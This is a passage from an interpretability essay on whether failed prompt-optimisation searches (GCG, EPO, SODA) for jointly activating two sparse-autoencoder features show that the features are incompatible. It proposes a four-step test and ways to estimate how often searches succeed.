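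These results concern whole activation vectors and correct answers, not SAE features on a single token, and they don't show that the overlap causes the errors. The score also ignores sign, so it treats nearly parallel and nearly opposite directions as equally harmful, although they are opposite extremes for the joint-response limit. When two encoder directions are parallel, it is easy to activate both features but hard to tell which property is present, since either one raises both. A successful joint search on nearly parallel features is therefore weak evidence that the model represents two things at once. Success on perpendicular features is much harder to explain by a single shared property.

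## The case that the search failed

The other three readings all assume that no prompt activates both features strongly. A failed search can't establish that, because search methods regularly miss prompts that exist, even with only one feature to activate. In the comparison on Gemma 2 2B by Cardoso and colleagues, ADAPT found good prompts for a substantial share of the features where GCG failed.

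A corpus can show that the search failed in the same way. If an optimised prompt has an activation ratio of 0.6, some passage in the corpus activates the feature two thirds more strongly, so the search missed a stronger input. The comparison slightly favours the corpus, because its passages are usually longer than the ten-token prompt and can supply more context.

### Identical starts, different results

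Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron and reached peaks from 2.4 to 10.2. Each run started from different random prompts, so the spread reflects both the starting prompts and chance during the search.

To separate the effect of the starting prompt from that of GCG's random sampling, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 features, three times from each of two starting prompts. One prompt was model-written text and the other was random tokens. Runs from the same prompt differed only in the positions and tokens that GCG sampled, yet the median gap between the strongest and weakest result was 0.20 of the feature's corpus maximum. For a feature with a corpus maximum of 100, three runs from the same prompt might end at 55, 65 and 75.

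Three runs understate the full spread of results. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a typical gap of 0.20 among three runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.13, and six runs would typically span about 0.3. The 50 features came from the last three layers and included many that had been difficult for GCG, so results for easier features probably vary less.

This noise affects partial successes as well as failures. If a joint search brings two features to 0.8 of their corpus maxima, that could be the highest they can reach together, or the run may have been unlucky and both features could reach 1 together.

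### A weak guide to good tokens

GCG uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try. Cardoso and colleagues tested how well this works by replaying GCG's best and worst runs on 50 features from across the model's layers. They generated 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and another 64 from the model's own predictions. They looked up the gradient rank of every swap that raised the activation.

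The helpful swaps from the gradient's shortlist were spread almost evenly across it, whereas an accurate ranking would have clustered them near the top. The top ranks did account for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the gradient occasionally ranks an excellent token highly. Many helpful swaps from the model's predictions had mediocre gradient ranks, and some were near the bottom. The tokens in those last ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting, which the gradient seems to systematically rank too low.

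When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient ranked higher improved the activation more often. The gradient can therefore narrow the vocabulary to a promising group of tokens, but it's a poor guide to choosing among them. A search that tests only 32 shortlisted tokens per round can easily miss the one it needs.

### Why two targets are harder than one

A prompt is a local optimum if no change the search can make improves it, even though a better prompt exists further away. Thompson and colleagues found that EPO and GCG frequently get stuck at such prompts. A method that swaps one token at a time gets stuck when every possible swap lowers the score.

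A second feature makes this more likely, because the two features may need different changes at the same time. Suppose a search has found a prompt on which feature A has an activation of 40 and feature B is inactive. Activating B requires both a new word early in the prompt to set the context and a new last token on which both features can fire. The table gives the score for each possibility under the L0.1 norm used in both joint experiments, without an offset.

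| Prompt | Feature A | Feature B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| New early word only | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| New last token only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both changes | 30 | 10 | about 18,000 |

Making both changes together raises the score enormously, but making either one alone lowers it, so a search that keeps only improvements never reaches the combination. Graham and colleagues ran into the same problem. EPO and GCG sometimes recovered a one-token password but never a longer phrase, because a partial match earned no reward.

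Trying pairs of swaps at random isn't practical. A ten-token prompt with 512 shortlisted tokens at each position has 5,120 possible single swaps and about 11.8 million possible double swaps. With the GCG settings Cardoso and colleagues used, each prompt gets 1,600 trials over the whole run, equal to nearly a third of the single swaps from one prompt but only about one in 7,000 of the double swaps.

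Some methods make larger changes. Shabalin and colleagues' version of EPO resamples one token in every candidate and gives each token a further chance of changing, which adds about 1.5 changes on average. These changes let the search escape some local optima. However, the extra tokens come from the model's predictions, which favour words that fit the existing text, and a word that introduces an unrelated second subject usually doesn't fit.

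### Searching for a prompt that certainly exists

When a search for an input that activates both features fails, we can't tell from the failure alone whether such an input exists. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, avoided this uncertainty for a related problem. They gave a model a hidden prompt, recorded the scores it assigned to every possible next token, and tested whether each search method could reconstruct the prompt from those scores. Because the prompt always existed, any failure was due to the search method.

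The paper that introduced SODA, a method for recovering prompts, compares it with existing methods on 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens, using a small model trained on children's stories. GCG recovered 11.8 per cent of the prompts exactly, and the best of the other existing methods recovered 19.7 per cent. SODA recovered 79.5 per cent, with a limit on computing time similar to GCG's.

SODA fills each position with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary, rather than swapping tokens, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. After each step, it takes the heaviest token at each position and checks whether those tokens form a solution. Although Saini and colleagues reject continuous searches that round optimised embeddings to the nearest tokens, SODA shows that a carefully designed continuous search can work well. Neither joint experiment on SAE features used one.

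SODA regularly shrinks its weights towards zero, and without this step its success rate fell from 79.5 to 20.0 per cent. Without its periodic resets, the rate was 44.2 per cent. Skapars and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each method and model. Thompson and colleagues found that settings also have a large effect on EPO, but they had not searched systematically for good ones.

Prompt length also had a large effect. On GPT-2 Small, the model in the Wonder Woman experiment, SODA recovered 99.3 per cent of three-token prompts, 29.4 per cent of seven-token prompts and 0.2 per cent of ten-token prompts. These figures don't measure how often joint maximisation succeeds, because reconstructing one exact prompt is much harder than activating two features, which many different prompts might do. But the SODA experiment shows that a respected method can miss most of the answers to a problem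 that a better method largely solves.

### What six failures are worth

Suppose that a prompt for a pair exists and that a single run finds it with probability p. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of n runs miss it is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 10 per cent, six runs will all fail 53 per cent of the time even though the prompt exists. Reducing that chance to below 1 per cent takes 44 runs. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p, along with the time required at about 80 seconds per run, the speed that Cardoso and colleagues report.

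| Chance that one run succeeds | Chance that six runs all fail | Runs needed to bring this below 1% | Time for those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 459 | 10 hours |
| 5% | 74% | 90 | 2 hours |
| 10% | 53% | 44 | 1 hour |
| 25% | 18% | 17 | 23 minutes |
| 50% | 2% | 7 | 9 minutes |

Only independent runs count towards the total. The eight prompts in an EPO population descend from a single prompt after each restart, so they are closer to one attempt than to eight. SODA makes no random choices until its first full restart, so rerunning it up to that point gives the same result.

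The formula also requires the success rate for the pair in question, and an average over many pairs can be misleading. A method might never find the prompts for half of all compatible pairs and find them for the other half in 20 per cent of runs. Its average success rate would be 10 per cent, yet 44 runs would all fail on about half of the compatible pairs. More runs of the same method would not help with those pairs.

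Even when p is correct, the probability that a prompt exists also depends on how likely it was before any search. If that prior probability was 50 per cent and p is 10 per cent, six failures lower it to 35 per cent, and 44 failures lower it to about 1 per cent. Skapars and colleagues leave out the prior probability. SODA found 90 per cent of four-token prompts within 1,000 iterations, and they infer that a failed search of that length rules out a four-token prompt with 90 per cent confidence. That is about right if the prompt was as likely to exist as not. If the prior probability was 90 per cent, one failure still leaves a 47 per cent chance that the prompt exists.

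### A test in four steps

None of these groups has run a test that separates the four interpretations of a failed pair. The test proposed here combines methods that researchers already use for other purposes. It searches for activation vectors that activate both features in four progressively smaller sets: all vectors, those that some string of tokens can produce, those that fluent text can produce, and those that occur in an existing corpus. A pair passes a step if both features reach a chosen threshold, such as 0.7 of each feature's corpus peak, on the same token.

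| Step | What the search may use | Reading that a first failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any realistic activation vector | The geometry rules out the pair |
| 2 | Any string of tokens | The search was too weak, or, if the controls succeed, the features are separate or the autoencoder has divided one concept |
| 3 | Fluent text | The two properties can occur together but hardly ever do in natural language, or the fluency penalty was too heavy |
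| 4 | Text in a corpus | People rarely write about both, or the corpus is too small |

Each set contains the next, so the best possible result cannot rise from one step to the next. If a corpus passage activates the pair more strongly than anything the free-token search found under the same length limit, the search was too weak. Thompson and colleagues saw a similar reversal for single directions, when EPO limited to predictable text did slightly worse than a corpus scan.

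The first step takes a real activation vector on which one feature is high and finds the smallest change that also raises the other feature to the target level. It uses no prompts, and for an SAE that computes each feature separately, the change can be calculated exactly, so a weak optimiser can't be the cause of a failure. The pair fails if the change is much larger than the usual distance between the vectors of two ordinary tokens. This limit is needed because a long enough vector can activate any two features whose encoder directions are not exactly opposite.

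A failure at this step could still be caused by the SAE. In the toy model of feature absorption, the parent and child encoder directions have a cosine of about −0.71, although the true features are perpendicular. Repeating the step with a different SAE for the same layer would help identify such cases.

Passing the first step doesn't show that a suitable prompt exists. A model with a fixed context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so the vectors it can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that, in a transformer with smooth activation functions, steering almost surely moves a vector off all of these points. The proof doesn't establish how close the nearest reachable vector is, which matters more for a joint search.

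At the second step, the search should run without a fluency penalty, from many independent starts, and with at least two methods. A failure at this step is the hardest to interpret, because either a weak search or incompatible features could cause it. A probe can show that the SAE is responsible if it detects both concepts on a token where only one feature fires.

A pair that passes the second step is possible, even if it fails a later one. The Wonder Woman pair is the only published pair known to fall between the second and third steps, since Shabalin and colleagues got both features high only with a very weak fluency penalty. On this evidence, both features can be high together, but only in unusual text. EPO's trade-off curve could show how unusual the text must be, by giving the lowest cross-entropy at which both features reach the threshold.

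### Pairs with known answers

The second step is informative only if the same search works on pairs known to be compatible. Clarke and colleagues have identified candidates, such as the "some of" and "all of" features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which both fire on "many of". Researchers would first record the highest joint activation for such a pair in a corpus, then start the search from random tokens and count how many runs reach that level to estimate p.

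Pairs like this are probably too easy. Both features fire on the word "of", so a search that activates one is already close to activating the other. A better control would use unrelated features that both activate strongly on a single corpus token. The researchers would hide the passage containing that token from the search, as Skapars and colleagues hid their prompts, and see how often the search finds an equally good prompt. They could also rerun ADAPT from fresh starts on the Marvel and magnets features, for which a prompt is already known.

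The controls should be as hard to activate as the pairs under test. Cardoso and colleagues define a single feature's hardness as 1 divided by its average activation ratio over a whole GCG run. If a feature's activation averages half its corpus peak during the run, its hardness is 2. If both features in a failed pair have a hardness of 4, controls with a hardness of 1 would be a weak test of the search.

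Search difficulty also makes it harder to show that two local features exclude each other. Graham and colleagues found that every method reached lower activation ratios on local features than on features spread over a phrase or longer. Optimised prompts also gained less over the corpus on features that respond to few different tokens. Cardoso and colleagues suspect that these kinds of features can't be high together, but either exclusion or a difficult search could explain why a pair of them fails. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the lower ratios, since a feature that responds to a single word may already be near its limit in the corpus, which leaves an optimised prompt little room to improve.

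Separating these causes takes many pairs. Researchers could sort pairs by the angle between the encoder directions, by locality (both features local, one local, or neither), and by how often the features fire together compared with chance. Three levels of each would give 27 groups, and 20 pairs per group would make 540 pairs. At 80 seconds per run, ten runs on each pair would take one processor about five days. The pairs that failed could then get more runs.

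The pattern across failures would be more informative than any single failure. If failures became steadily more common as the angle between the two features grew, geometry would be the likely cause. If they were concentrated among local features that fire on different tokens, including features that are easy to activate alone, the features would probably be separate. If failures followed the hardness scores and became rarer with more runs, the search would be the cause. A divided concept would be most likely where features fire together less often than chance predicts, even though probes find both concepts on the same tokens.

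### When repeated failure counts

A search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists, but each failure still makes it somewhat less likely that one does. The drop is larger when the method is better at finding existing prompts. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a prompt exists and one run fails. If the method finds existing prompts 11.8 per cent of the time, as GCG did in the reconstruction test, the probability falls to 47 per cent. With SODA's rate of 79.5 per cent, it falls to 17 per cent.

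Failures by several methods are stronger evidence that no prompt activates both features if the methods have different weaknesses. GCG depends on a noisy gradient, while beam search uses no gradient but can't go back and change earlier words. If both fail many times on a pair and succeed on matched controls, anyone who still blames the search has to explain why a prompt for this pair is so much harder to find. The methods might share a weakness, since both build or change a prompt one token at a time. If they also use the same formula to combine the two activations, both could get stuck where two changes have to happen together. It would therefore help to add a method like SODA, which adjusts every position at once.

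The published failures don't meet this standard. Shabalin and colleagues tried several formulas for combining the two activations, so their difficulty with the Wonder Woman pair wasn't specific to one formula. But neither they nor Cardoso and colleagues report how many runs they made on a failed pair, or how often the same search succeeded on pairs known to be compatible.
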